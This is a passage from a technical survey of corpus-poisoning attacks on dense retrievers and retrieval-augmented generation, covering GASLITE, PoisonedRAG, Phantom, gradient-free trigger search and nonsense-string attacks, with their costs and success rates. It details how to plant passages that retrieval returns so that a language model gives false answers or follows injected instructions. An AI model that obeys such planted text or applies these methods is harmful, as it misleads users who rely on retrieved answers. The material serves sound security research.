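Su and colleagues built shortlists for the same random passage using AGGD, HotFlip and random choice, then checked which lists contained the best candidate found by any of the three. AGGD's list contained it more than 85% of the time and HotFlip's less than 13%. The test didn't measure how close either list comes to the best swap in the whole vocabulary.

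AGGD's advantage over HotFlip in the finished passages depended on the retriever. Against ANCE, one AGGD passage succeeded for 80.9% of test queries, compared with 65.7% for HotFlip, but against Contriever the figures were 92.5% and 91.1%. Random shortlists, which use no gradient, reached 80.2% on Contriever and 31.0% on ANCE. Measuring candidates exactly and keeping the best therefore produces most of the success against an easy target, but choosing good candidates to measure matters more against a difficult one. Su and colleagues tested against a sample of 10,000 passages, which is easier to beat than a full corpus.

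### GASLITE

GASLITE, Ben-Tov and Sharif's algorithm, modifies three parts of the procedure. Each passage begins with a fixed statement that the attacker wants people to read, followed by a 100-token trigger, and the algorithm changes only the trigger.

**Averaged gradients.** A gradient gives the slope at one exact passage, and swapping a single token can change that slope. In each round, GASLITE therefore makes 50 copies of the trigger, changes one random token in each, and averages the gradients of all the copies. The average reflects the slope across nearby passages, so it depends less on any single one.

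GASLITE then picks 20 positions at random and works through them in order. At each one, it measures the 128 most promising tokens exactly, keeps the best (or the existing token, if none beats it), and updates the passage before moving to the next position. All 20 positions share the same averaged gradient, so the 50 gradient computations behind it don't have to be repeated for each position. Each swap makes the shared gradient slightly more out of date, which is one reason its quality matters so much here.

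The search works on lists of tokens, but the attacker has to plant text, which the retrieval system's tokeniser may split into different tokens. For example, a search might choose the fragments "foot" and "ball" side by side. Printed together they become "football", which many vocabularies store as one token with its own vector. The system then embeds a different list of tokens from the one the attacker optimised. To avoid this, GASLITE converts each candidate to text and back to tokens, and discards those that change.

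Earlier evaluations often missed that tokens can change when a passage is converted to text and tokenized again, because they scored the tokens directly. When Ben-Tov and Sharif ran Zhong and colleagues' attack on single known queries and planted the resulting passages as text, the passages reached E5's top 10 for 35% of the queries. Pasting the query after the attacker's statement worked for 59%. Ben-Tov and Sharif attributed the attack's poor result mainly to the token changes.

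To see what each part contributes, they removed the parts one at a time while attacking E5 with a single passage about Harry Potter. They measured success on the queries used to build the passage, so the figures measure the quality of the search, not how well it generalises.

| Version | Cosine with mean query | Queries with passage in top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full GASLITE | 0.975 | 84.6% |
| One swap per round | 0.973 | 80.7% |
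| No check on re-tokenisation | 0.971 | 74.4% |
| Gradient from one passage only | 0.966 | 71.2% |

The best and worst versions differ by less than 0.01 in cosine similarity but by 13 points in success rate. E5's embeddings lie in a narrow cone, so genuine passages have high, closely packed scores, and a gain of a few thousandths can move the adversarial passage above many of them. Each figure comes from five runs, which differed by as much as 7 points, so the order of the middle two rows is less certain than the gap between the top and bottom rows.

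Ben-Tov and Sharif also tried replacing the mean query with a sum over separate queries, and success fell to 7.2%. The two objectives are mathematically the same, so the drop reflects the slower search. The summed version also lacked gradient averaging, and they note that their code is better suited to the mean.

They then ran four methods for 4,000 seconds each on the same type of graphics processor. GASLITE produced higher similarity than Zhong and colleagues' attack and than GCG and ARCA, two methods designed to find jailbreak prompts, which they adapted to the mean-query target. Its results also varied least between runs. As in Zhong and colleagues' tests, the starting text made little difference. The number of candidates per position mattered more, and 100 to 200 worked best. Beyond 200, the extra tokens ranked lower by gradient and seemed to add little.

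### Searching without gradients

Many companies use an embedding model available only through a paid service, such as OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. An attacker can't compute gradients through such a model but can open an account, submit text and receive its vector. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) built an attack for this situation in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*. It targets one known question at a time. The attacker writes a payload first, then searches for a short trigger to place in front of it, scoring each trigger by the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the question and the whole planted text.

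Their algorithm adapts the cross-entropy method, which statisticians originally devised for simulating rare events. Instead of one current passage, it maintains a table of probabilities giving, for each of the trigger's 10 positions, how likely each token is to appear there. At first every token is equally likely. Each round has four steps:

1. Sample 5,000 triggers by drawing a token for each position from its probabilities.
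2. Score all 5,000 through the embedding service.
3. Keep the best fifth, 1,000 triggers.
4. Count how often each token appears at each position among those 1,000, and move the probabilities towards these shares.

If $p_i(v)$ is the current probability of token $v$ at position $i$ and $\hat p_i(v)$ its share among the best fifth, the update is

$$p_i^{\text{new}}(v) = 0.45\,p_i(v) + 0.55\,\hat p_i(v)$$

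For instance, if a vocabulary has four tokens, each with probability 0.25, and one of them fills the position in half of the best triggers, that token's probability rises to $0.45\times 0.25 + 0.55\times 0.5 = 0.39$. A token that appears in none of them falls to 0.11. It can still be sampled in a later round, so the search is less likely to lose a good token through bad luck. After 30 rounds, the attacker takes the best trigger found.

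The total is $5{,}000\times 30 = 150{,}000$ calls to the embedding model. A naive search would fill the positions from left to right, trying every token at each and keeping the best. With 10 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000, that takes 500,000 calls, more than three times as many, and it never revises a position it has filled. Chang and colleagues report a cost of \$0.21 per question with OpenAI's small model or Voyage AI's voyage-3.5-lite, and \$0.76 with Alibaba's more expensive model. At the same price per call, the naive search would cost about \$0.70 on OpenAI's model, so the saving is useful but both amounts are small. The attacker sends the calls to the embedding provider from their own account, so none of them reach the system under attack. The attacker needs to know or correctly guess which embedding model that system uses.

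Chang and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If the trigger's score is a sum of separate contributions from each position,

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x_i)$$

then the search very probably finds a trigger within a small margin of the best one, using a number of calls that grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The assumption, called linearity, means that a token adds the same amount whatever its neighbours are. It explains why the update works. A helpful token raises the score of every trigger it lands in, so it turns up in the best fifth more often than chance would put it there.

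Real encoders are not exactly additive, since they interpret each token in the light of the others. Chang and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that many encoders average their token outputs, which makes the result less sensitive to word order. Some of their results support the point about order. When they scattered the trigger's tokens randomly through the planted text, most models still retrieved it more than 80% of the time, but OpenAI's did so only 6% of the time. However, an encoder could be insensitive to order without being additive, because two words could reinforce each other wherever they stand.

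Linearity is also not enough to guarantee such a low bound. If only one token out of 50,000 raised the score at a given position and the rest left it unchanged, any method would need about 25,000 calls on average to find it, even with a perfectly additive score, because each call tests one token per position. The guarantee must therefore also depend on many tokens being nearly as good as the best one. This is plausible for a natural question, since many words are related to a topic like wifi. The experiments are better evidence than the bound, because the search also worked well on OpenAI's model, where position matters a great deal.

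### Searching without queries

All of these searches start from queries, either a sample or a single known one, whereas the attack in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li and Lupart, 2025) starts from a document. The goal is to generate nonsense text whose embedding is close to that of a genuine passage, so that the retriever returns it for the same queries. The attacker needs the retriever's weights but no queries.

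Li and Lupart's method moves vectors freely, as an image attack does, and converts them to text with a separate model. Besides the single embedding used for search, an encoder produces one output vector for each token, which reflects both the token and its context. Li and Lupart first trained a reconstruction model to recover the original tokens from these vectors. It was right for about 99% of tokens, even on Wikipedia passages outside its training data.

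For each target document they then train a second, very small network, which shifts the document's output vectors. The training balances two aims:

$$L = L_{\text{MSE}} - \min(L_{\text{CE}},\,5)$$

$L_{\text{MSE}}$ is the average squared distance between the shifted vectors and the originals, and training aims to keep it small. $L_{\text{CE}}$, the cross-entropy, measures how improbable the original words are when the reconstruction model is given the shifted vectors. Training aims to make it large, so that the text comes out different. Without the limit of 5, the network could keep lowering the loss by making the original words ever more improbable, without keeping the shifted vectors close to the originals. If the cross-entropy is averaged over tokens in natural logarithms, as is usual, the reward stops once the original tokens have a typical probability of $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. Li and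 Lupart tried other ways to balance the two aims, including different weights, and found them unsatisfactory.

Finally, the reconstruction model picks the most likely token at each position to produce the planted passage. This step is the weak point because the retriever encodes the new text from scratch. Training keeps the shifted vectors close to the originals, but nothing in the formula forces the new text's embedding to be in the same place.

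Against the retriever SimLM, the continuous method took an average of 117 seconds to generate a passage over six datasets, compared with 448 for the accelerated HotFlip. These times exclude training the reconstruction model, which the attacker does once for each retriever. Which method was more effective depended on the cutoff, although Li and Lupart describe them as comparable. HotFlip's passages entered the top 10 more often on all six datasets. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, they did so for 77% of queries, against 49% for the continuous method. The continuous method did better in the top 50 on four of the six datasets. Its text is also more like ordinary language, which makes it harder for fluency filters to catch.

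To attack a whole corpus, Li and Lupart group its documents with k-means and imitate the document nearest the centre of each group. Li and colleagues had tried a simpler version with HotFlip, targeting the mean embedding of a group of passages instead of the mean query embedding. Both approaches require knowledge of the corpus instead of the queries. Li and Lupart argue that this is easier to obtain, because an attacker can type in questions and collect the documents returned, whereas other people's questions are usually private. This argument is convincing for a public website, but less so for a company's internal files, which an outsider may be able to add to but not search.

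### Computing costs

The number of texts that a search has to encode is a rough measure of its cost that does not depend on the hardware.

| Method | Tokens chosen | Candidate texts encoded | Gradients computed | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 50 | 500,000 | 5,000 | Weights, sample queries |
| AGGD | 30 | 300,000 | 2,000 | Weights, sample queries |
| GASLITE | 100 | Up to 256,000 | 5,000 | Weights, sample queries |
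| Cross-entropy search | 10 | 150,000 | None | Embedding service, one known query |

The counts for the first three methods follow from their standard settings. They can't be used to rank the methods, because a text of over 100 tokens takes longer to encode than one of 50, and a trigger for one question is easier to build than a passage for thousands. Chang and colleagues also ran their search on models they hosted themselves. On one NVIDIA H100 processor, it took 1.6 minutes per question for the MS MARCO version of Contriever and 7.6 minutes for the larger Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B.

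The computing time for a broad attack grows with the number of passages. Zhong and colleagues planted 500 in their largest experiments, which at four hours each would occupy one processor for 83 days. They said they used 50 passages in most of their tests because their computing resources were limited. At 15 minutes each, 500 passages take a little over five days. An attacker with a list of known questions pays per question, so 1,000 questions at \$0.21 each cost \$210.

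An attacker may be able to reuse an optimised trigger with other payloads. Chang and colleagues put a trigger optimised for one payload in front of others of various lengths. It raised the similarity to the target question every time, from around -0.1 to as much as 0.76. They did not test whether the new texts reached the top-k, so an attacker who changes the payload might still have to search for a new trigger when the genuine passages for a question score highly.

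## Which queries an adversarial passage reaches

Zhong and colleagues ran the first broad test. They optimised one passage against the training questions of Natural Questions, planted it among 2.7 million Wikipedia passages and put new questions to the retriever Contriever. The passage entered the top 20 results for 84.2% of the new questions. The same method did badly against DPR-nq, a retriever Karpukhin and colleagues had trained on labelled questions from Natural Questions. A single passage reached none of the new questions, and 50 passages reached 18.8%.

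Later studies explain much of this gap. Success depends on the retriever, the passages already in the corpus and, most of all, how much the attacker knows about the questions. An attacker who knows the exact wording nearly always succeeds, and one who knows only the topic often does. Getting a passage retrieved whatever the user asks is much harder. Most of these studies count a success when a planted passage enters the top 5, 10 or 20 results, and the rates here are for systems with no defence.

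### One known question

Ben-Tov and Sharif gave their attacker access to the retriever's weights. They drew 50 queries from MS MARCO and added one adversarial passage per query to its 8.8 million passages. Every adversarial passage opened with a toxic statement unrelated to the query, followed by a trigger optimised with GASLITE. Each passage ranked first for its query on all nine retrievers. The statement alone never entered the top 10. When they used the query itself as the trigger, the passage entered the top 10 for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the retriever.

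Newer embedding models were no more resistant. Against GTE-ModernBERT, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and Stella, the last two built on large language models, the GASLITE passage always entered the top 10 and ranked first for at least 96% of queries. Attacking Qwen3-Embedding didn't require optimisation, since a passage with the query pasted in ranked first 98% of the time.

An attacker who lacks the weights but can call the embedding model does nearly as well. Chang and colleagues took 100 queries from each of 11 corpora, planted one text per query and checked whether the retriever returned it in the top 5. The payload was an instruction to give a fixed answer, unrelated to the query's subject. Without a trigger, the retriever never returned the text. With a ten-token trigger, it returned the text for 94.1% of queries on average. Eight corpora were at 97.8% or higher, and the lowest three were a COVID-19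 collection (87.6%), a collection of debate arguments called ArguAna (77.5%) and MS MARCO (74.0%). The average fell to 63.0% with five-token triggers and 28.4% with three-token triggers.

All of those figures come from one embedding model, gte-modernbert-base. Chang and colleagues tested the same instruction on seven other models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba, and report near-perfect retrieval, but only on FiQA, a set of financial questions. The results across many corpora and across many models therefore come from separate experiments.

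The finding that unoptimised text is never retrieved also applies only to off-topic payloads. A false answer to a question is usually on the same topic as the question. When Chang and colleagues planted false statements without any trigger, Contriever returned them in its top 5 for 56% of Natural Questions queries and for all the HotpotQA queries they tried. A one-token trigger raised the Natural Questions figure to 86%, and a two-token trigger raised it to 100%. It is therefore much easier to get a falsehood retrieved than an instruction.

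**Corpus competition.** Chang and colleagues explain the differences between corpora by what they call the corpus competition level, the similarity between a query and the k-th ranked passage in the clean corpus. This is the same threshold $\tau_q$ that a planted passage has to beat. In the router company's help desk, with $k = 2$, the level for the wifi question was 0.48, the score of the red-light ticket. If the staff had written three articles on lost connections, each scoring above 0.9, a stranger's ticket would need to score more than 0.9 to be retrieved.

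The measurements fit this account. On NFCorpus, a small medical collection, the average level was about 0.64 and the attack always succeeded. On MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for queries where the attack worked and 0.82 where it failed, so the easiest targets are questions that the corpus answers badly. Chang and colleagues saw no link between success and corpus size, since FEVER, with 5.4 million documents, was as vulnerable as collections of a few thousand. Size still matters within a single corpus, because adding documents can raise the k-th score but never lower it.

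In *NONSENSE*, Gupta (November 2026) showed that a planted text needs little resemblance to an answer. The test started from a 256-character string of filler and changed one character at a time, keeping only changes that moved the string's embedding closer to the query's. This method requires the model's scores but not its weights. It rejected any string that contained a word from the query, and the results looked like keyboard noise.

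Gupta compared each finished string with the best passage that human judges had marked as relevant to the query. Across five retrievers and seven datasets, the string had the higher average score in 32 of 35 combinations, and its median rank in the full corpus was first in 28. With Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the string outscored the relevant passage on 42% of queries in ArguAna, the lowest share for any dataset, and on 95% in a set of scientific papers, the highest. With BGE-M3, another recent model, the share ranged from 19%, again on ArguAna, to 95%. Random strings almost never outscored the relevant passage.

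Neither Chang and colleagues' triggers nor Gupta's strings worked well on ArguAna. Its queries are whole arguments averaging 193 words, so a short text may not match everything in them. The corpus also contains many similar arguments.

The search was also quick. On three of the retrievers and five of the datasets, 10,000 attempted changes were enough to outrank the relevant passage for 73% of queries, and 50,000 were enough for 89%. However, Gupta's largest corpus had only 57,600 documents, and the strings carried no payload. Adding one would have made the search harder.

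### Questions on one topic

Attackers rarely know the exact wording of a question, so Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight topics that recur in MS MARCO queries, such as vaccines, mortgages and the iPhone. They gave the attacker half of the queries on each topic and tested on the other half. Ten passages, about 0.00011% of the corpus, entered the top 10 for more than half of the unseen queries on six of the nine original retrievers. The table also covers the three newer models and an attack with 100 passages on general search queries.

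| Retriever | Similarity | Ten passages, one topic | 100 passages, general queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 100% | 93.6% |
| Contriever-MS (further trained on MS MARCO) | Dot product | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| E5 | Cosine | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| ANCE | Dot product | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| mMPNet | Dot product | 55.6% | 5.7% |
| GTE-ModernBERT | Cosine | 53.5% | Not tested |
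| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Cosine | 43.0% | Not tested |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| aMPNet | Cosine | 26.5% | 0.5% |
| Stella | Cosine | 20.3% | Not tested |

Success rates varied widely by topic. On Stella, the passages reached the top 10 for 35% of Harry Potter queries but 11% of mortgage queries. With ten planted passages, nearly all unseen queries on all nine original retrievers had at least one of them in the top 100. This matters for systems that first retrieve a long list and then shorten it.

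The unseen queries might be near copies of the ones the attacker had, so Ben-Tov and Sharif also measured success on only the 30% of test queries least similar to any in the attacker's sample. Success fell from 64% to 57% for iPhone queries and from 72% to 59% for mortgage queries, so most of the effect remained. They also tested an attacker who had no real queries and asked a language model to write about 250 per topic. This sometimes worked as well as using real queries, but the results depended on the quality of the generated ones.

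Simpler methods did much worse than GASLITE. One is to summarise the top results for a topic into a passage, on the theory that similar text will also rank highly. This method reached 2% of mortgage queries and 18% of Harry Potter queries, while GASLITE reached 72% and 81%.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested a topic with strong competition. They invented a phone brand and added 200 passages promoting rival phones to MS MARCO, including direct answers to questions a shopper would ask. Ten plain advertisements for the invented brand never entered E5's top 10, but ten optimised ones did for 76.2% of unseen shopping questions. Passages mentioning the iPhone or Apple, which made up 1.3% of the corpus, appeared in the top 10 for about the same share of these questions.

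*TROPT* also used ten passages, aimed at the average embedding of a set of target queries. It reports success rates of 72% to 76% on MS MARCO for E5 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The attack on OpenAI's model used random search instead of gradients.

### Questions containing a chosen word

An attacker may want a passage to be retrieved only when a user mentions a particular company or person. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) built such passages in *Phantom*. They call the chosen word a trigger, although it appears in the user's question and not in the planted passage.

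Their attacker collects ordinary queries $q_1$ to $q_n$, which need not be related, and makes a second copy of each with the chosen word $w$ added at the end. The search then looks for a passage $a$ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\mathrm{sim}(q_i,a) - \mathrm{sim}(q_i\oplus w,\,a)\right]$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that the second text follows the first. The passage should score low on the plain queries and high on the same queries with the word. With the dot product, the sum simplifies in the same way as the average similarity in a broad attack:

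$$L = (m_{\text{without}} - m_{\text{with}})\cdot E_P(a)$$

Here $m_{\text{without}}$ and $m_{\text{with}}$ are the mean vectors of the two sets. The attacker again has a single target, the direction in which the word moves the average query. Suppose the plain queries average (0.6, 0.2) and the copies with the word average (0.5, 0.7). The difference is (-0.1, 0.5), and a passage at (-0.2, 1) lies in that direction. It scores 0.08 against the first mean and 0.6 against the second.

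Chaudhari and colleagues planted one such passage in MS MARCO for each chosen word and used Contriever to retrieve the top 5 passages for each query. They tested each word with 25 queries and repeated every test three times. For the six words in their main tests, including "netflix", "xbox" and "lebron james", the planted passage appeared in the top 5 for between 89.3% (67 of 75 trials) and 100% of queries. A passage that only repeated the chosen word never appeared, so the optimisation was necessary.

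That rate counts only queries that contain the word, so it doesn't measure how often the passage appears for other queries. The main results also rely on Contriever, which makes them hard to extend to other retrievers.

### Any question at all

In their 2025 reproduction of HotFlip attacks, Li and colleagues reran Zhong and colleagues' code on the same five retrievers. The table gives the top-20 success rates on unseen Natural Questions queries.

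| Retriever | One passage, original | One passage, rerun | 50 passages, original | 50 passages, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 80.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Contriever-MS | 0.5% | 48.4% | 80.9% | 96.0% |
| DPR-nq | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 7.0% |
| DPR-mul (DPR trained on several datasets) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.3% | 24.4% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 1.0% | 34.3% | 34.5% |

Li and colleagues reproduced most of the original results, but not those for Contriever-MS. One passage reached 48.4% of queries in their rerun, compared with 0.5% in the original paper. They suspect a typing error and got no reply when they wrote to ask. A single misprint can't explain all the differences, though, because the rerun was higher in all six tests of this retriever. On MS MARCO with 50 passages, it gave 95.3%, compared with 34.9% originally. A difference in settings or model version seems more likely.

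The rerun's MS MARCO figures deserve less weight than those for Natural Questions. The five from single runs (97.7%, 95.3%, 4.7%, 25.6% and 11.6%) are all multiples of 1/43, which suggests a test set of 43 queries rather than the 6,980 the paper lists.

Zhong and colleagues also planted 500 passages, under 0.02% of the Natural Questions corpus, and reached at least half of the unseen queries on every retriever they tested. An attacker who can add that many passages can therefore reach many queries even against the stronger retrievers.

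Contriever appears in a large share of attack studies, including those of Zhong and colleagues, Zou and colleagues and Chaudhari and colleagues, but it is a poor test case because it is unusual, mainly in how long attackers can make its vectors. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, planted passages' vectors averaged 8.51 in length, against 1.69 for genuine ones. Against Dragon+, a stronger dot-product retriever, the planted vectors were only 8% longer than the genuine ones (70.87 against 65.65), and the attack had little effect.

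Contriever's training used no labelled questions, which may also make it more vulnerable, since Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that retrievers are weaker on queries unlike their training data. One passage filled with sample queries on a topic reached 16% of unseen queries on Contriever and none on the other eight retrievers.

Contriever's weakness to nonsense strings disappeared when Gupta scored its vectors by cosine similarity, and it resisted them slightly better than E5 did. A success rate on Contriever is therefore hard to interpret unless the study reports which similarity measure it used, and it is not a reliable guide to retrievers in general.

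GASLITE better shows what a broad attack can do elsewhere. Ben-Tov and Sharif sampled 25,000 training queries from MS MARCO, made 100 passages and tested them on about 7,000 unseen queries. The median success rate across nine models was 9.5%, for E5. They report 5% to 20% success on most models, but only four of the nine fall in that range. Three are below it, and both versions of Contriever are far above it.

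These rates depend on the questions as well as the retriever. When the same number of passages targeted Natural Questions instead of MS MARCO, success rose to 45.4% on E5 and 41.3% on ANCE, but only from 0.9% to 3.7% on MiniLM. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute the difference to MS MARCO queries being harder to attack.

### Carrying a passage to another corpus or retriever

An attacker may not have access to the target's corpus or know what kind of questions its users ask. Zhong and colleagues took the 50 passages they had built from Natural Questions and planted them in eight other collections, again using Contriever. The planted passages appeared in the top 20 results for 94.1% of questions in FiQA, 97.2% in a set from Quora and 90.0% in a COVID-19 collection. The lowest figures were 76.1% for scientific papers and 69.6% for ArguAna.

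Overlap between the questions explains only part of this. When Zhong and colleagues planted only the passage whose query group was closest to each test question, success fell from 94.1% to 74.0% on FiQA and from 76.1% to 28.6% on scientific papers. Passages built for unrelated questions had therefore accounted for much of the success, as expected if long vectors helped them everywhere. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that GASLITE passages also worked on other query sets, with the highest success on specialised ones.

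Getting an adversarial passage to work on another retriever is far harder. Zhong and colleagues tested passages made for Contriever on Contriever-MS, a close relative, and the success rate stayed below 0.5%. Between unrelated models it was zero. Li and colleagues tested every pairing of seven retrievers and found a success rate of 0.0% in most cases. Ben-Tov and Sharif saw some transfer within model families, such as between E5 and Arctic, which was trained starting from E5, but it weakened as the range of targeted queries grew.

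Chang and colleagues' triggers are the main exception. Triggers optimised on any Qwen embedding model worked well on the others in the family, though those from the smallest one succeeded only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model. Triggers optimised on OpenAI's model transferred best, with an average success rate of 74% across the eight models and over 60% on every one except Contriever.

This is probably because each of their triggers targets one known question and can reuse its words. For a question about a fantasy series with enslaved worlds and alien species, the search found a trigger containing "Worlds", "enslaved", "Alien" and "Fantasy". Any competent encoder will place those words near the question. Gupta's strings could not use words from the query, and they hardly transferred between retrievers. On four of five datasets, a string built for one retriever scored higher than the relevant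 passage on another for at most 15.6% of queries.

A broad attack therefore usually requires knowing which retriever the system runs. The retriever may not be hard to guess, since MiniLM had over 300 million downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face by February 2025.

The trigger may also end up in a different position from the one the attacker optimised it for, because the system splits and merges text when it cuts documents into passages. Chang and colleagues optimised triggers for the start of a text and then inserted them further in. Most models still returned the text more than half the time, but the rate for OpenAI's model fell from about 80% to nearly zero when the trigger started at position 20. This sensitivity to position doesn't really protect the model, since a trigger optimised for the end of the text succeeded 60% of the time.

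### Retrievers with one vector per token

Some retrievers do not compress a passage into a single vector. ColBERT, the best known, keeps one vector for each token of the query and of the passage. For every query token, it finds the most similar passage token, and it adds up those best scores:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p) = \sum_{i}\max_{j}\; q_i\cdot p_j$$

ColBERT's token-level matching removes some of the advantage of a passage that sits halfway between many queries. Suppose a query has token vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a genuine passage has the same two. ColBERT gives that passage a score of $1 + 1 = 2$, while a planted passage whose tokens all lie at (0.7, 0.7) gets $0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4$. If a dot-product retriever averaged the token vectors instead, the query and the genuine passage would both have the vector (0.5, 0.5), and the planted passage would score 0.7 to the genuine passage's 0.5.

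To score well on ColBERT, a planted passage needs a token close to each part of the query, and more tokens to match many queries, so passage length matters more than for single-vector retrievers. In Zhong and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, 50 passages of 50 tokens reached the top 20 for 11.5% of unseen queries, and 50 passages of 250 tokens did so for 20.1%. On DPR-nq, the 50-token passages reached the top 20 for 18.8%, so ColBERT was no safer than the stronger single-vector retrievers.

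Gupta's strings, each built for one query, also did worse against ColBERTv2, a later version. They beat the best relevant passage for 2.3% of queries on ArguAna and for 60.9% on a set of questions about English usage. Across the seven datasets, the median rank of a string ranged from 2 to about 625. The ban on query words may have made ColBERTv2 look safer than it is, because copying a word from the query is the easiest way to supply a passage token that matches it, and a real attacker could do this.

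## Being retrieved and changing the answer

Gupta's nonsense strings could outrank genuine passages, but they contained no answer for a language model to repeat. To change an answer, an attacker needs a passage that the retriever selects and that leads the model to give the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues set out these two requirements in their PoisonedRAG attack, and several later attacks build on them.

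### The retrieval and generation conditions

The attacker in PoisonedRAG picks a target question and a wrong answer to it, the target answer. A planted passage meets the retrieval condition if it appears in the top-k for that question. It meets the generation condition if, once in the context, it makes the model give the target answer. The model reads only the top-k, so a passage outside it cannot affect the answer, and a passage inside it that the model ignores has no effect either. The success of a single planted passage is therefore a product:

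$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{target answer}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". The formula leaves out cases in which the model would have given the target answer without any attack.

Results from Chang and colleagues fit the formula closely. With a one-token trigger, their false passages for Natural Questions reached the top 5 for 86% of queries, and the attack succeeded for 50% of queries when Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, wrote the answers. With a two-token trigger, the figures were 100% and 58%. In both cases, the attack succeeded for about 58% of the queries where a false passage was retrieved, so the second token improved retrieval without changing the effect of a retrieved passage.

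Zou and colleagues compared passages that meet only one condition, either being retrieved or changing the answer, with passages that meet both. They planted their usual five passages for each of 100 target questions from Natural Questions. Contriever retrieved the top five passages for each question, and Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers. They ran the same test on HotpotQA, whose corpus has 5.2 million passages.

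| Planted text | Natural Questions: planted share of top 5 | Natural Questions: attack success | HotpotQA: planted share of top 5 | HotpotQA: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% | 100% | 6% |
| Nonsense optimised for retrieval | 99% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Text optimised only against a language model | 0% | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| A false statement alone | 48% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
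| The question, then a false statement | 96% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

The planted share is the average fraction of the top five retrieved passages that were planted. It is not the retrieval success rate, so dividing attack success by it would be meaningless. A question with two planted passages in its top five counts as only 40% in that average, but those two may be enough to change the answer.

The nonsense text, made with Zhong and colleagues' method, filled the top 5 but almost never produced the target answer. The retriever never returned the text optimised against a language model with GCG, the jailbreak method. This result gives little evidence about whether such text could have changed PaLM 2's answer, because Zou and colleagues had optimised it against a different model, Vicuna-7B.

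On HotpotQA, false statements succeeded every time without a trigger. HotpotQA questions average about 18 words, twice the average in Natural Questions, and often name several people or works, so a false answer probably repeats most of the question's content.

Across eight language models, including GPT-4, and three datasets, the version of PoisonedRAG with no access to the retriever succeeded for 88% to 99% of targeted questions. With all of English Wikipedia as the corpus (21 million passages), it succeeded for 95% of targeted questions from Natural Questions. The planted passages reached the top 5 retrieved passages for 0.3% of 1,000 other questions and changed none of the answers. *TriShieldRAG* reran the attack on Natural Questions with the same planted texts but a different retriever and different language models. It reports 79% success without a defence, compared with the original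 97%, and attributes the gap to those substitutions.

### Trigger and payload

The two conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. A search that rewrites a false statement to raise its similarity to the question may also destroy the words that persuade the model. Zou and colleagues avoided this by building each passage $P$ from two parts joined end to end, a trigger $S$ for retrieval and a payload $I$ for generation:

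$$P = S\oplus I$$

GPT-4 first wrote the payload, a passage of about 30 words supporting the target answer, from the question and that answer. It then answered the question with this passage as its only context. If it did not give the target answer, it wrote a new passage, for up to 50 tries. On average it needed between one and three tries.

An attacker with no access to the retriever uses the question itself as the trigger. One who has the retriever's weights starts from the question and optimizes it with HotFlip, leaving the payload unchanged. The extra access helped little. On Natural Questions, the HotFlip passages took every place in the top 5, but both versions of the attack succeeded for 97% of questions. On HotpotQA, the version with the weights succeeded for 94%, compared with 99% for the version without them. Zou and colleagues suspect that HotFlip's odd words interfere with the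 passage's meaning, and that the plain question may also help to persuade the model.

Their figures for passages without a separate trigger suggest how much optimizing for retrieval can reduce attack success. When the attacker had the weights, such passages took 93% of the top-5 places on Natural Questions, up from 48%, yet success fell from 69% to 51%. On HotpotQA, success fell from 100% to 71% with no change in retrieval. The most likely explanation is that the search altered the false statement itself.

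### When the question works as a trigger

In PoisonedRAG, putting the question in front of the payload was enough to get it retrieved because the payload was already about the question. When Chang and colleagues put the question in front of an unrelated instruction to answer "Yes", the retriever returned the text for only about 20% of queries on ArguAna.

As a simplified example, suppose a passage's embedding is the average of its trigger and payload vectors, the question's embedding is (1, 0), and the lowest-ranked passage in the top-k has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the question.

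| Payload | Payload vector | Cosine, payload alone | Cosine with the question in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer to the question | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated instruction | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.71 |

Putting the question in front of the payload raises the false answer above the retrieval threshold but does not raise the instruction far enough. In practice, length also makes the instruction harder to retrieve. The one Chang and colleagues used was nearly 60 words long, about twice the length of a PoisonedRAG payload, so a short question in front of it has less influence on the embedding.

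The ArguAna figure probably exaggerates the problem. Chang and colleagues compared methods at equal trigger lengths, and a trigger of 10 or 15 tokens can hold only the opening of a 193-word query. Zou and colleagues found a milder effect on Natural Questions. Planted texts that included the whole question in an instruction to give the target answer took 73% of the top-5 places, compared with 96% for texts that gave the question followed by a false statement.

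### One planted passage among genuine ones

Zou and colleagues tested each payload as the only context, on the premise that a passage that works alone will probably also work alongside others. Their main experiments hardly test this premise, because five planted passages leave almost no room for genuine ones in a top 5. In a separate experiment, they fixed how many of the five retrieved passages were planted:

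| Planted passages among five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

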